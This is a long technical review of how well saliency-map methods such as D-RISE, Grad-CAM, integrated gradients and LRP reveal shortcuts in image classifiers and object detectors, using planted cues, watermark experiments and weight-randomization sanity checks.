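Finally, a small, sharp dot is about the easiest cue for D-RISE to find. If the dot fits inside one cell of the 16 × 16 grid, about half of the masks hide it completely, and the detector's score changes each time. The Earth behind a satellite might cover 100 of the 256 cells. Suppose a detector reports a solar panel only when at least 30 of those cells, no matter which, are visible. A random mask leaves about 50 of them visible, with a standard deviation of 5, so fewer than 30 are visible in roughly one mask out of 60,000. In a run of 5,000 masks, enough of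 the Earth is almost always visible. The Earth then gets the same value on the map as the empty sky, although painting it out would remove the detection.

Large, spread-out cues are also common outside the laboratory. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) describes networks that judge a building's damage partly from the buildings around it. Neighbouring buildings are usually in similar condition, so this improves accuracy on average but causes errors on exceptions, such as a ruin among intact houses. If a saliency map can reveal reliance on a blue dot, that is weak evidence that it would reveal reliance on a whole street.

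### Planted cues in image classifiers

Researchers have used planted cues to test saliency maps more thoroughly on classifiers than on detectors. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) made 64 × 64 pixel images with a black background and up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box (10 × 10 pixels) and a small box (4 × 4). By choosing which images got which label, they trained networks to follow seven rules. Under the simplest rules, the answer depends only on the large box or only on the letter. Under one of the harder rules, it depends on whether the small box is present if the large box is there, and on the letter if it isn't.

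They then tested each network on new images of every combination of objects to make sure it followed its rule. This gives a better answer key than the blue dot because they know how the objects work together.

A map succeeded if more than half of its total brightness was on the relevant objects, and failed if the irrelevant objects got more brightness than the relevant ones. On the simple rules, most of the ten methods did reasonably well on average, though only a version of DeepLIFT succeeded on every combination. On the five harder rules, only one method succeeded on every combination, and it did so for only one rule. Under the harder rule described above, most methods succeeded in a case where the network had to read the letter, but all of them failed when the large box was present. Maps made with integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object whichever rule the network followed,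 so a user could not have told the rules apart.

The success measure is hard to meet when the object is small. The small box covers 16 of the 4,096 pixels. If a map gives those pixels a value of 1 and all others 0.01, only 28% of the brightness is on the box, and the map doesn't succeed. This may explain part of the decline when Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. In the worst cases with those photographs, every method was far below the threshold, even on the simple rules. The failure measure avoids this problem because it compares objects with each other, and failures were still concentrated on the harder rules.

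The hydrant detector probably belongs with the harder rules, since it uses both the object and the cue. But Kim and colleagues tested only methods that pass a signal back through the network. They did not test D-RISE, which covers parts of the image instead, so their results count against gradient maps of detectors but not against D-RISE.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) used more realistic images: X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. From the hand X-rays, the network had to estimate the age group of the patient's bones. As a cue, the researchers added a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one group (children before puberty).

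They confirmed the reliance with a "spurious score". They took images without the cue that the network had assigned to another class, added the cue, and measured the fraction that switched to the cue's class. For example, if they added a hospital tag to 200 such X-rays and 180 switched to "pre-puberty", the score would be 0.9. They counted a network as reliant if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

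The table shows how similar the maps for the hand X-rays are to an ideal map that marks only the cue. Identical images score 1 and random ones score well below 0.1. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass.

| Method | Network relies on the tag | Sound network, tag in the image | Network relies on the blur |
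|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

Maps of a network that ignores the tag (second column) look nearly as much like the ideal map as maps of a network that relies on it (first column). For Gradient, the difference is only 0.09. A bright tag on a map would therefore give a doctor little reason to think that the network used it. The maps hardly showed the blurred background when the network relied on it, which supports the worry about large cues.

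Petsiuk and colleagues did not train a second detector on unmarked images to check whether its maps would also highlight the dot. The map for the real stop sign does not highlight the dot, which is reassuring, but this is only one example.

### What has followed for detectors

Research on explaining detectors has mostly used other tests, such as deletion and insertion in *EIVE*. There still seems to be no benchmark that plants cues in a detector's training data and measures how often saliency maps highlight them, though recent work provides several parts of one.

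The benchmark *ContextShift* (2026) changes an object's surroundings while keeping the object itself. It tests detectors rather than saliency maps, and it distinguishes between cases where the new context stops the detector from producing a candidate box for the object and cases where it lowers the detector's confidence in the box. Results like these could provide behavioural evidence for judging a saliency map without retraining the detector.

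Any such benchmark should compare maps from detections of equal confidence. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) found that deletion scores correlated strongly with detection confidence, with rank correlations between 0.70 and 0.82. If false hydrants tend to have lower confidence than real ones, their maps might score differently for that reason alone. Even at equal confidence, the scores differed between two driving-video datasets, so a method that passes on one kind of scene may not pass on another.

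Planting a cue also doesn't guarantee that the model learns it. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) paired sounds in the training data, such as birds with wind and dogs with a ticking clock. Removing the paired sound hurt recognition of four targets but not of dogs. Without this check, a benchmark would have marked a correct map as wrong for not highlighting the clock.

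Two studies of image classifiers varied how often the cue appeared. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in pictures of dogs. As the share of dogs with the patch rose, the network mistook more ships with a patch for dogs, and more of the brightness in its maps fell on the patch. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) planted a watermark to help a network tell zebras from horses. When about a quarter of the images had the watermark, the watermark already ranked around 2.3 among twelve kinds of image region, although its absence changed accuracy by only 3.6%. When the network relied on the watermark alone and its absence changed accuracy by 50%, the rank rose only to about 1.5. The maps would have given an early warning that the network was using the watermark, but they were a poor guide to how much it relied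 on it.

### Cues that somebody suspects and cues that nobody does

Everyone who made or read the hydrant maps knew about the dot. An engineer who receives a finished detector wouldn't know about such a cue, and Adebayo and colleagues studied this situation. They conclude that gradient maps can help confirm that a model relies on a visible cue if the user maps images that contain the cue and makes the maps for the class associated with it. Someone who doesn't suspect a cue, such as a hospital tag, might never choose those images.

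The researchers also tested whether the maps of reliant and sound networks differ on images without the cue, since a difference might alert an engineer who had never seen the cue. For three of the four methods, the two sets of hand X-ray maps had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' scale. The maps therefore differed, but those of two sound networks might differ as much, and an engineer would not know from the maps to look for a tag.

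In the same study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Some participants saw only the network's predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, and influence ranking finds the training images that mattered most. The numbers are median ratings.

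| Explanation | Sound network, uninformed | Sound network, informed | Reliant network, uninformed | Reliant network, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for uninformed participants, because a median of 3 is not a rejection. This is a strict reading, since SmoothGrad maps lowered the rating of the reliant network from 4 to 3 and left the sound one at 4, which means they did make people somewhat warier of the reliant network. Still, few engineers would want to rely on a tool that only shifts a user's judgment from "probably" to "maybe". Only informed participants with TCAV rejected the reliant network, and TCAV requires the user to name the concept in advance.

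Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that people may miss information in the maps. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, all on simple computer-drawn shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single map which kind of network had produced it. On one of their two data sets, this classifier was right at least 98% of the time, even for images that contained no cue and belonged to an unrelated class, where people could see nothing unusual in the maps.

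This is good evidence that reliance on a cue leaves traces throughout a network's maps. But the classifier needed 140 networks whose reliance on that cue was already known, so it is little use for finding a cue nobody suspects. The traces might also come from any difference in the training images rather than from the reliance itself.

Average maps are a more practical way to search. Petsiuk and colleagues' average map for hydrants has a bright patch at the top left corner, which might well have alerted someone who didn't know about the dot. Their discovery about sinks and taps, described earlier, also began with an average map, and nobody had planted that cue, so maps can reveal unexpected cues. But averaging relies on the cue always being in the same place relative to the box. The Earth may be above the satellite in one frame and to its left in the next, and averaging would blur it.

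Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, search inside the network instead. They found that ordinary maps of detectors often just resemble the predicted box. Their method computes how much each filter contributed to a detection and makes a separate map for each filter, then uses the object annotation to measure how much of that contribution comes from the background. In a related model that outlines objects, they found a filter for vertical bars through which the model used a hurdle to recognise a horse. The annotation is more useful here than in the pointing game, because it directs the search to the background. Dreyer and colleagues then checked their findings by interacting with the model.

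It may be easier to look for odd behaviour directly. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) looks for triggers that attackers have hidden in a detector's training data. When the researchers placed objects on ten different backgrounds, the detector's confidence in ordinary objects fluctuated, while its confidence in the trigger stayed steady. This difference can reveal a trigger even when nobody knows what it looks like. Finding the Earth would require looking for the opposite, a component whose confidence depends unusually strongly on the background. *SpurLens* (2025) automates a similar search in AI models that answer questions about images, by comparing their performance on photographs with and without a possible cue. For 20 pairs of objects and cues from COCO, its estimates had a correlation of 0.988 with those based on human labels.

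Some cues have no location for a map to show. Kuturin and colleagues point out that common collections for training detectors of AI-generated images store the real photographs as JPEG files and the generated ones as PNG. A model can then learn compression traces, which are spread over the whole picture. They argue that researchers should rule out such shortcuts before evaluating explanations, because otherwise even a faithful map only shows "the wrong cause".

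### Planting the Earth

Meni and colleagues' satellite detector would suit the same design, because most of its training images were computer-generated. Nearly every satellite has a body and solar panels, so the cue should be paired with a rarer component, such as the thruster. An engineer could render the training images so that the Earth is in view exactly when a thruster is visible. A second detector would train on the same satellites with the Earth added at random.

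The engineer would next check what the detectors had learned, using a version of the spurious score. It would measure how often the detector reports a thruster when the Earth is added to a frame without one, and how often it misses the thruster when the Earth is removed from a frame that has one. If the first detector shows neither effect, it hasn't learned the shortcut and can't be used to test maps. Training more detectors with the Earth behind 60% or 80% of the thrusters would produce weaker shortcuts, which are probably closer to those that arise by accident.

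The engineer would make saliency maps only after this, for detections of equal confidence from both detectors. Suppose a method highlights the Earth for 90 out of 100 thrusters that the first detector found because of the Earth. If the method also highlights the Earth for 70 out of 100 thrusters found by the second detector, a highlighted Earth is weak evidence of a shortcut. Eigen-CAM could easily produce such a result because it is biased towards large regions.

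The engineer could repeat the test with a small bright star in place of the Earth. A method that finds the star but misses the Earth has a problem with large cues, which could not have shown up in the hydrant experiment. Masks with much larger cells might help D-RISE, since they would sometimes hide most of the Earth at once. A colleague could also test for unsuspected shortcuts by choosing the cue and the component in secret, and the engineer would have to name both from the maps.

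## Watermarks that attract the map whether or not they matter

If a saliency map highlights the Earth both for a detector that learned the shortcut and for one that didn't, the reason may be that the Earth is conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this on image classifiers in *Feature salience – not task-informativeness – drives machine learning model explanations*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, varied what a watermark revealed about the answer, and measured how much the maps changed.

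### Three kinds of training, one set of test images

The researchers used 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, at a size of 128 × 128 pixels. The watermark was a pale, translucent logo with a line of text, and it covered about 12% of the picture. They made three versions of the data and trained separate networks on each:

- **Shortcut:** 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have the watermark, so it is a sign of a dog.
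- **Balanced:** half of the dogs and half of the cats have it, so it reveals nothing about the answer.
- **Clean:** no image has it.

Accuracy alone shows which networks relied on the watermark. The study measures accuracy as the chance that a random dog gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat, so guessing gives 50%. In the experiments with randomly placed watermarks, the shortcut networks scored 91.8% on shortcut images but only 79.3% on balanced ones. The balanced networks scored about 88% on both.

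Clark and colleagues then made maps with five methods that work back from the network's output to the pixels. Integrated gradients appeared earlier, and Gradient SHAP is a related method that approximates Shapley values. Deconvolution sends a signal backwards through the network and keeps only its positive parts. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the pixels, layer by layer. They used two variants of it, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ.

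Each network received the same test images twice, once with the watermark and once without. The measure is the relative importance of the watermarked area:

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{average importance of a pixel in the watermarked area}}{\text{average importance of a pixel in the whole image}}$$

A value of 1 means the area's share of the total importance matches its share of the pixels. At a value of 2, the watermark covers 12% of the pixels and gets about 24% of the total importance. The table gives the averages for dog images, with the watermark always in the same place.

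| Method | Shortcut networks, no watermark in the image | Shortcut networks, watermark | Balanced networks, watermark | Clean networks, watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.04 | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.11 | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.11 | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| LRP-ε | 1.15 | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.00 | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |

With integrated gradients, adding the watermark to the image raised the value from 1.11 to 1.80 for the shortcut networks. Making the watermark uninformative during training lowered it only to 1.64. The watermark received the most importance in the clean networks, which were trained without watermarks. An edge-detecting filter that uses no network scored 1.58 on the same images.

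Across all the networks, the presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the method. When the researchers compared only the shortcut and balanced networks, the difference in training explained 2% to 3% of the variation.

Those last figures slightly understate the effect of training on the methods' maps, because they pool images with and without the watermark, and training should matter mainly when the watermark is present. A rough calculation from the study's averages and standard errors suggests that, among watermarked dogs alone, training explains about 12% of the variation for integrated gradients and 21% for LRP-αβ.

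That is still too little for a user. Suppose a user has the value for one watermarked dog and must guess whether it came from the shortcut networks or the balanced ones. If the values follow a bell curve, the best guess would be right about 65% of the time with integrated gradients and 70% with LRP-αβ, compared with 50% by chance. The user could correctly tell whether the picture has a watermark from the integrated gradients value about 96% of the time, but they could do that without a saliency map.

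### Why bright pixels score high

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that 1 stood for the darkest pixels and 0 for the brightest. The pictures contained the same information and the networks learned about equally well. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermarked area now got less importance than the same area without a watermark. The same happened with integrated gradients for the shortcut and balanced networks.

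This can happen with integrated gradients because, with a starting value of 0, a pixel's importance is its own value times the average slope along the path. A watermark pixel with a brightness of 0.9 and an average slope of 0.2 has an importance of 0.18. On the reversed scale, the same pixel has the value 0.1, and a network that behaves identically has a slope of −0.2. The size of the pixel's importance therefore falls ninefold, to 0.02, even though the picture is the same.

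Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra importance on the reversed scale, which suggests that they respond more to sharp edges than to brightness. So the features that make a watermark conspicuous differ somewhat between methods.

A second experiment used 30,000 COCO photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the brightness of whole images. In the shortcut version, the researchers darkened half the animal images and brightened half the vehicle images. The resulting networks relied heavily on brightness, and their accuracy fell from 96.8% to 64.3% when brightness no longer predicted the answer.

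For these networks, a dark picture indicated an animal as reliably as a bright one indicated a vehicle. A map that reflected this information should therefore have given lightness extra importance in both. Four of the five methods gave it more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, however the networks had been trained. Only Deconvolution behaved as hoped, raising the importance of lightness slightly in both dark and bright pictures, and only for the shortcut networks.

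All the networks were small and of one standard type, and the methods ran with their default settings, which limits how far the study's results generalise. Clark and colleagues also didn't control how conspicuous the cats and dogs were, so the animals may have received at least as much importance as the watermark.

### When the right answer is also the conspicuous one

The experiment re-examines a famous success of saliency maps. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied LRP to an older type of image classifier and found that the map for a horse picture highlighted a source tag in the corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the data set had one. Cutting the tag out weakened the "horse" decision, and adding one to a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

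The edits show that the shortcut was real. Clark and colleagues' results suggest that the bright tag on the map was weaker evidence for the shortcut than it seemed, because the map might have highlighted a tag even if the model didn't rely on it.

But conspicuousness can't explain everything in the earlier study. Lapuschkin and colleagues also mapped a neural network on the same horse picture. That map highlighted the horse and rider, and cutting out the tag hardly affected the network's decision, even though the tag was equally conspicuous for both models. The models were of very different kinds, so this comparison is less clean than one between two networks that differ only in training. By grouping many maps automatically, the researchers also found that the neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the image. This padding was mostly plain blue and inconspicuous,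 yet changing it strongly affected the output.

The 2026 study does undermine the practice of validating a method on cases where the correct region also stands out. Brain lesions often contrast with the surrounding tissue, and researchers who insert artificial lesions into scans to build tests tend to make them stand out too. A method that only marks conspicuous things would score well on such a test. The test with the blue dot beside the fire hydrant has the same weakness. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) had already compared maps between pairs of models and pairs of inputs, and found some methods more likely than others to mark features that mattered less.

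Clark and colleagues call for benchmarks in which the informative features match the rest of the image statistically and blend into the background. For example, the sign of a dog could be a slight change in the grain of the grass, with the same average brightness and contrast as the grass around it. It would also make sense to add a bright, uninformative logo to the same pictures. A method that marked the grass and not the logo would have shown that it can find an informative feature that isn't conspicuous, which no test with a conspicuous cue can show.

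### Two bright things against black space

In the Earth frame, Meni and colleagues treated heat on the Earth as distraction and heat on the satellite as a sign of what led to the detections. The Earth is large, bright and textured against black space, and a sunlit satellite is also bright, with sharper edges. A map that highlights whatever is conspicuous could highlight either one, so heat on either would not show that the detector relied on it.

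This inference comes from a study of classifiers, not detectors. PEEK and Eigen-CAM also display the activity in a layer, whereas the five methods that Clark and colleagues tested trace the output back to the pixels. One observation is evidence against the inference: in the laboratory frame, PEEK highlighted vents and a camera that people could hardly see until they brightened the picture, so it doesn't simply highlight what people find conspicuous.

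An engineer could test the idea by replacing the Earth with something equally bright and textured that the detector had never seen, such as a disc covered in random patterns. If the disc got as much heat as the Earth did, and the confidence in the solar panel's box stayed the same with the Earth, the disc or black space, the engineer could learn nothing about that detection from the heat on the Earth. If the confidence changed, the heat might still be right, at least in one sense.

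### What would make the highlighted watermark an error

A network can respond to a region that reveals nothing about the class. In the random-position experiments, for example, the clean networks' accuracy fell from 89.7% on clean images to 85.0% when half of the images had a watermark. The watermark evidently interfered with their answers, so a map that highlighted it was correct about what affected the output. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) takes this side, arguing that methods that produce such maps do what they were built to do, which is to give a feature's local effect on the prediction relative to a baseline.

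The balanced networks are harder to judge. Their accuracy hardly fell when watermarks appeared, so they had learned to discount the watermarks. But a network may need to read a watermark's pixels to discount it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) calls such a feature a suppressor, meaning one that carries no information about the answer but helps the model clean up another feature that does. (Haufe is also an author of the watermark study.) The paper mentions lighting as a possible suppressor in images.

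The Earth could play this role for a satellite detector. Suppose the brightness of a panel is *s* + *d*, where *s* comes from the panel itself and *d* is light reflected from the Earth, and a patch of background shows *d* alone. The detector subtracts one from the other:

$$\hat{s} = (s + d) - d = s$$

With *s* = 3 and *d* = 2, the result is 5 − 2 = 3. It is also 3 over a brighter part of the Earth, where *d* = 4 and 7 − 4 = 3, and over the Earth's dark side, where *d* = 0. The Earth's brightness therefore gives this detector no information about whether a panel is there. But if an engineer paints only the background black, the result jumps to 5, because the reflected light stays on the panel and nothing cancels it. A deletion test would therefore score a map higher for highlighting the Earth. Haufe and colleagues make the same objection to faithfulness tests in general.

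Whether the highlighted Earth is an error depends on how the user interprets the highlighting. If it means that the output depends on these pixels, the map is right unless a realistic replacement would leave the detection unchanged. But the map is wrong if the highlighting means that the detector treats the Earth as a sign of a panel. Haufe and colleagues formalise a requirement close to this second meaning, that a method may mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the correct answer. By that standard, every highlighted watermark in the balanced condition is a false alarm, because the researchers had made the watermark independent of the animal.

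*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice should depend on how the explanation will be used. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the bank's model responds to, while a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug's action cares far more about the data than the model. An engineer approving a detector is closer to the applicant, and "faithful" here also means faithful to the model. By that definition, the watermark study doesn't prove that the balanced networks' maps were unfaithful, because it reports accuracy over whole test sets, not how much each output changed when the watermark disappeared.

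The measure also doesn't account for whether a pixel counted for or against the answer. For example, four watermark pixels might contribute +2, −2, +2 and −2 in a balanced network, and +3, −1, +3 and −1 in a shortcut network. The sizes add up to 8 in both, but the net effect is 0 in the balanced network and 4 in the shortcut network. Adding up the signed contributions might separate the two kinds of network better than the published values do.

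However, people who use maps to look for shortcuts usually see a heatmap without such totals, and they take a bright watermark as a sign that the model uses it as evidence. The maps failed for that purpose, since the watermark was nearly as bright when the networks had learned to discount it. An engineer who acted on such a map might retrain the subtracting detector to ignore the Earth, and it would then misjudge every panel lit by reflected light.

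## Maps of detectors whose weights have been scrambled

The networks in the watermark study had learned different things, yet their saliency maps differed little. A cruder comparison uses a network that has learned nothing. If a map looks the same after someone has replaced all the learned weights with random numbers, it can't explain what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests for image classifiers. (Adebayo also led the later study of hospital tags on X-rays.)

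### Random weights and shuffled labels

In the first test, the researchers randomized a trained network's weights layer by layer, from the output back towards the image, and made a new map after each step. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact.

In the second test, they trained new networks on images whose labels had been shuffled. Large networks can memorise shuffled labels, and the ones in this test reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. If the map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map explains nothing about how the scan relates to its diagnosis.

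Plain Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests, so Adebayo and colleagues say these methods pass. Guided backpropagation, the gradient method that discards negative signals, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, also failed.

The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. In a picture of a bird, they could still make out the bird after randomizing several blocks of layers. The pixel rankings also stayed similar when they ignored plus and minus signs. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

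When the starting image is black, integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's brightness by an average slope, and only the slope depends on the network.

| Pixel | Brightness | Trained slope | Trained map | Random slope | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Wing | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Head | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | −0.3 | −0.27 |

Both maps rank the head first, the wing second and the background last when the signs of the values are ignored, but the head drops to last when the signs are included. Many heatmaps show only the size of each value, so a user could easily mistake the random network's map for a real explanation.

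### Why some maps look like edge drawings

Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no model or training data, so its output can't explain why a network classified a photograph as a bird. Yet the output looked very similar to some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. It can also look like a convincing explanation, because many of the sharpest edges in a photograph belong to the object.

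The researchers use a very small network to show where the edges come from. It slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The slope of its output *l* with respect to a pixel *x* is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where the *w* are the nine weights of the filter, and *a* is 1 at positions where the filter's response is not negative and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly coloured region, all nine positions have the same *a*, so every pixel gets the same slope. Near an edge, some positions are on and others off, so the slope changes and a line appears on the map. Random weights can produce such lines just as trained ones can.

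### Three detectors, randomized in steps

Padmanabhan and colleagues applied the tests to three object detectors trained on COCO: Faster R-CNN and two single-pass detectors, SSD512 and the more recent EfficientDet-D0. They made maps for the class score and the box coordinates, using guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each. They sampled 15 detections at random and randomized 25%, 50%, 75% and finally all of the weights, starting with the last layers.

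The researchers then judged the maps of the fully randomized detectors by eye, using six questions. Each answer earned 1 or −1.

| Question about the map after randomization | Answer that earns 1 |
|---|---|
| Does it look like an edge drawing? | no |
| Does it highlight only the target object? | no |
| Does it highlight more than one object? | yes |
| Has its texture changed? | yes |
| Does it contain artefacts, such as a checkerboard? | no |
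| Has its range of values changed? | yes |

A map gets one more point if at least one answer earned a point. The best total is therefore 7. One bad answer reduces it to 5, and three reduce it to 1.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation, with or without SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients, with or without SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

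In one example image of a person, the SmoothGrad version of guided backpropagation produced only noise for the randomized EfficientDet-D0, sharp edges for SSD512 and a checkerboard pattern for Faster R-CNN. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the quality of an explanation depends more on the detector than on the saliency method.

The scores for guided backpropagation are poor support for this. The method discards negative signals only at a network's ReLU units, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. The paper notes that guided backpropagation then works like plain Gradient, which had passed the tests on classifiers. So the score of 7 may in effect come from a different method. Integrated gradients allows a fairer comparison, and with it the detectors differ by only one answer out of six.

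For the label test, the researchers used another version of SSD, which finds debris such as chains and drink cartons in underwater sonar images. They trained a second copy on random class labels and box coordinates with added random noise, until it reached an mAP of 80% on its training images. This copy's maps looked smoother. For a chain, they highlighted clearly different features, but for another object they differed only in texture and intensity. The researchers conclude that no method failed and recommend testing each class separately.

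Even an unchanged map would not have proved much in this test. A detector trained on shuffled labels still has to find the objects, unless the noise moves the boxes far away from them. It might use the pixels of a drink carton to produce the wrong label it had memorised. A faithful map would then highlight the carton for both detectors.

### Two verdicts on Faster R-CNN

The paper gives conflicting results for the weight test. The discussion says that all the methods pass it for detectors, while the figure captions and the conclusion say that Faster R-CNN fails. The conclusion also says that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both the weight test and the label test, although the paper describes the label test only for SSD.

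The scoring rule may explain the first contradiction. A method passes if it earns a point on any of the six questions, one of which is only whether the range of values has changed. Random weights will nearly always change the range, so almost no method could fail. In the sonar examples, the highest values of the two maps in each pair differed by a factor of more than ten trillion. A user would not notice this difference, because the software rescales each map to run from 0 to 1.

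The researchers also calculated structural similarity, which compares the local patterns of two images. It stayed high for guided backpropagation on Faster R-CNN even after they randomized every weight, which would normally mean that the map ignores the weights. They attribute the high score to the checkerboard pattern, which still looked similar after its centre had moved across the image. Structural similarity was a poor guide in the 2018 study too, where Grad-CAM scored about as high as the two methods that failed.

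Judging by eye avoids the problem with checkerboards, but it depends on good questions. The second question relies on the earlier assumption that the background doesn't fool the detector. Suppose a detector uses wall tiles to find kitchen sinks. If its map highlights the tiles before randomization and only the sink afterward, the map loses a point even though it has changed completely. A map that highlights everyone in a group photograph both before and after randomization earns the points for the second and third questions, even though it hasn't changed.

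### What a pass proves

A method may fail the test partly because of the image. Yona and Greenfeld made this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which Padmanabhan and colleagues summarise. If a photograph shows one satellite in black space, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the satellite because nothing else is there. Yona and Greenfeld therefore put several objects, or parts of objects, into one image, so that they know where the features relevant to a class are. Guided backpropagation passes this version of the test.

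That makes the original verdict on guided backpropagation too sweeping. But if a random network produces the same map of a bird as the trained one, a user still learns nothing about the trained network from that map, even if the method would do better on another picture.

Passing these tests is much weaker evidence than failing them. A saliency method could use a network's weights only to seed a random number generator, then draw a bright blob at a position set by the generator. Changing any weight would move the blob, so the method would pass both tests even though its maps explain nothing.

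In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained classifiers to recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers. For the ResNet18 network, Grad-CAM produced almost the same blob in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. For DenseNet121, which was equally accurate, the blob was usually in one of the lower corners. Its position evidently depended on the network, so these maps would probably change if someone randomized the weights.

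But the maps didn't mark what the networks used. Their deletion scores, where lower is better, were 0.486 for ResNet18 and 0.544 for DenseNet121, compared with 0.498 and 0.508 for deleting pixels in random order.

### The network, the method and the pairing

Jia and colleagues also asked whether some architectures are harder to explain. They paired each of four networks with a method suited to its structure. For ViT-Tiny, a transformer, they used Attention Rollout, which tracks how the network passes information between patches of the image, and for the other three they used Grad-CAM. As a control, they applied RISE, the classifier method that preceded D-RISE, to all four networks, with 4,000 randomly covered copies of each image. The table gives deletion scores.

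| Network | Paired method | Score of paired method | Score of RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.130 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.096 |
| ViT-Tiny | Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.093 |

ViT-Tiny did not stand out under RISE, so its advantage came from the method paired with it, not from being easier to explain by nature. Grad-CAM maps of ViT-Tiny scored 0.492, about as badly as a random order. The same network can therefore get an informative or a useless map depending on the method, which counts against a general rule that the model matters more than the method.

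The size of these gaps depends on how the pixels are removed. RISE, like D-RISE, has an advantage in any test that blacks out pixels. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead, ViT-Tiny lost its lead among the paired methods, and ResNet18 had the best score.

RISE also did badly on a second data set, photographs of manufactured products that the networks had to classify as good or defective. Its deletion score for ResNet18 there was 0.886, compared with 0.413 for Grad-CAM. This may be because a black patch on a product looks like a defect. The network would then classify the product as defective whichever part RISE covered, and the results would give RISE little information about the real defect.

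The product photographs came with outlines of the real defects. Among the paired methods, ViT-Tiny's maps overlapped best with the outlines, with an IoU of 0.244 against 0.141 or less for the others, but they had the worst deletion score, 0.770. Jia and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score is a property of the combination of network, saliency method and way of removing pixels. The networks were all classifiers, and the product results come from a single training run.

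### Driving and drone detectors

Hogan (2025), in *Explainable AI for Object Detection from Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a version of Grad-CAM adapted to YOLOv5. YOLOv5 predicts at three layers, each for objects of a different size, so the method produces three maps. Hogan randomized the convolutional layers one after another and compared the maps for "car" by eye. The maps changed noticeably when the first few layers were randomized, and Hogan concludes that the method passes the test. Randomizing layers beyond the one being mapped had less effect, which Hogan expected because information flows forward through the network.

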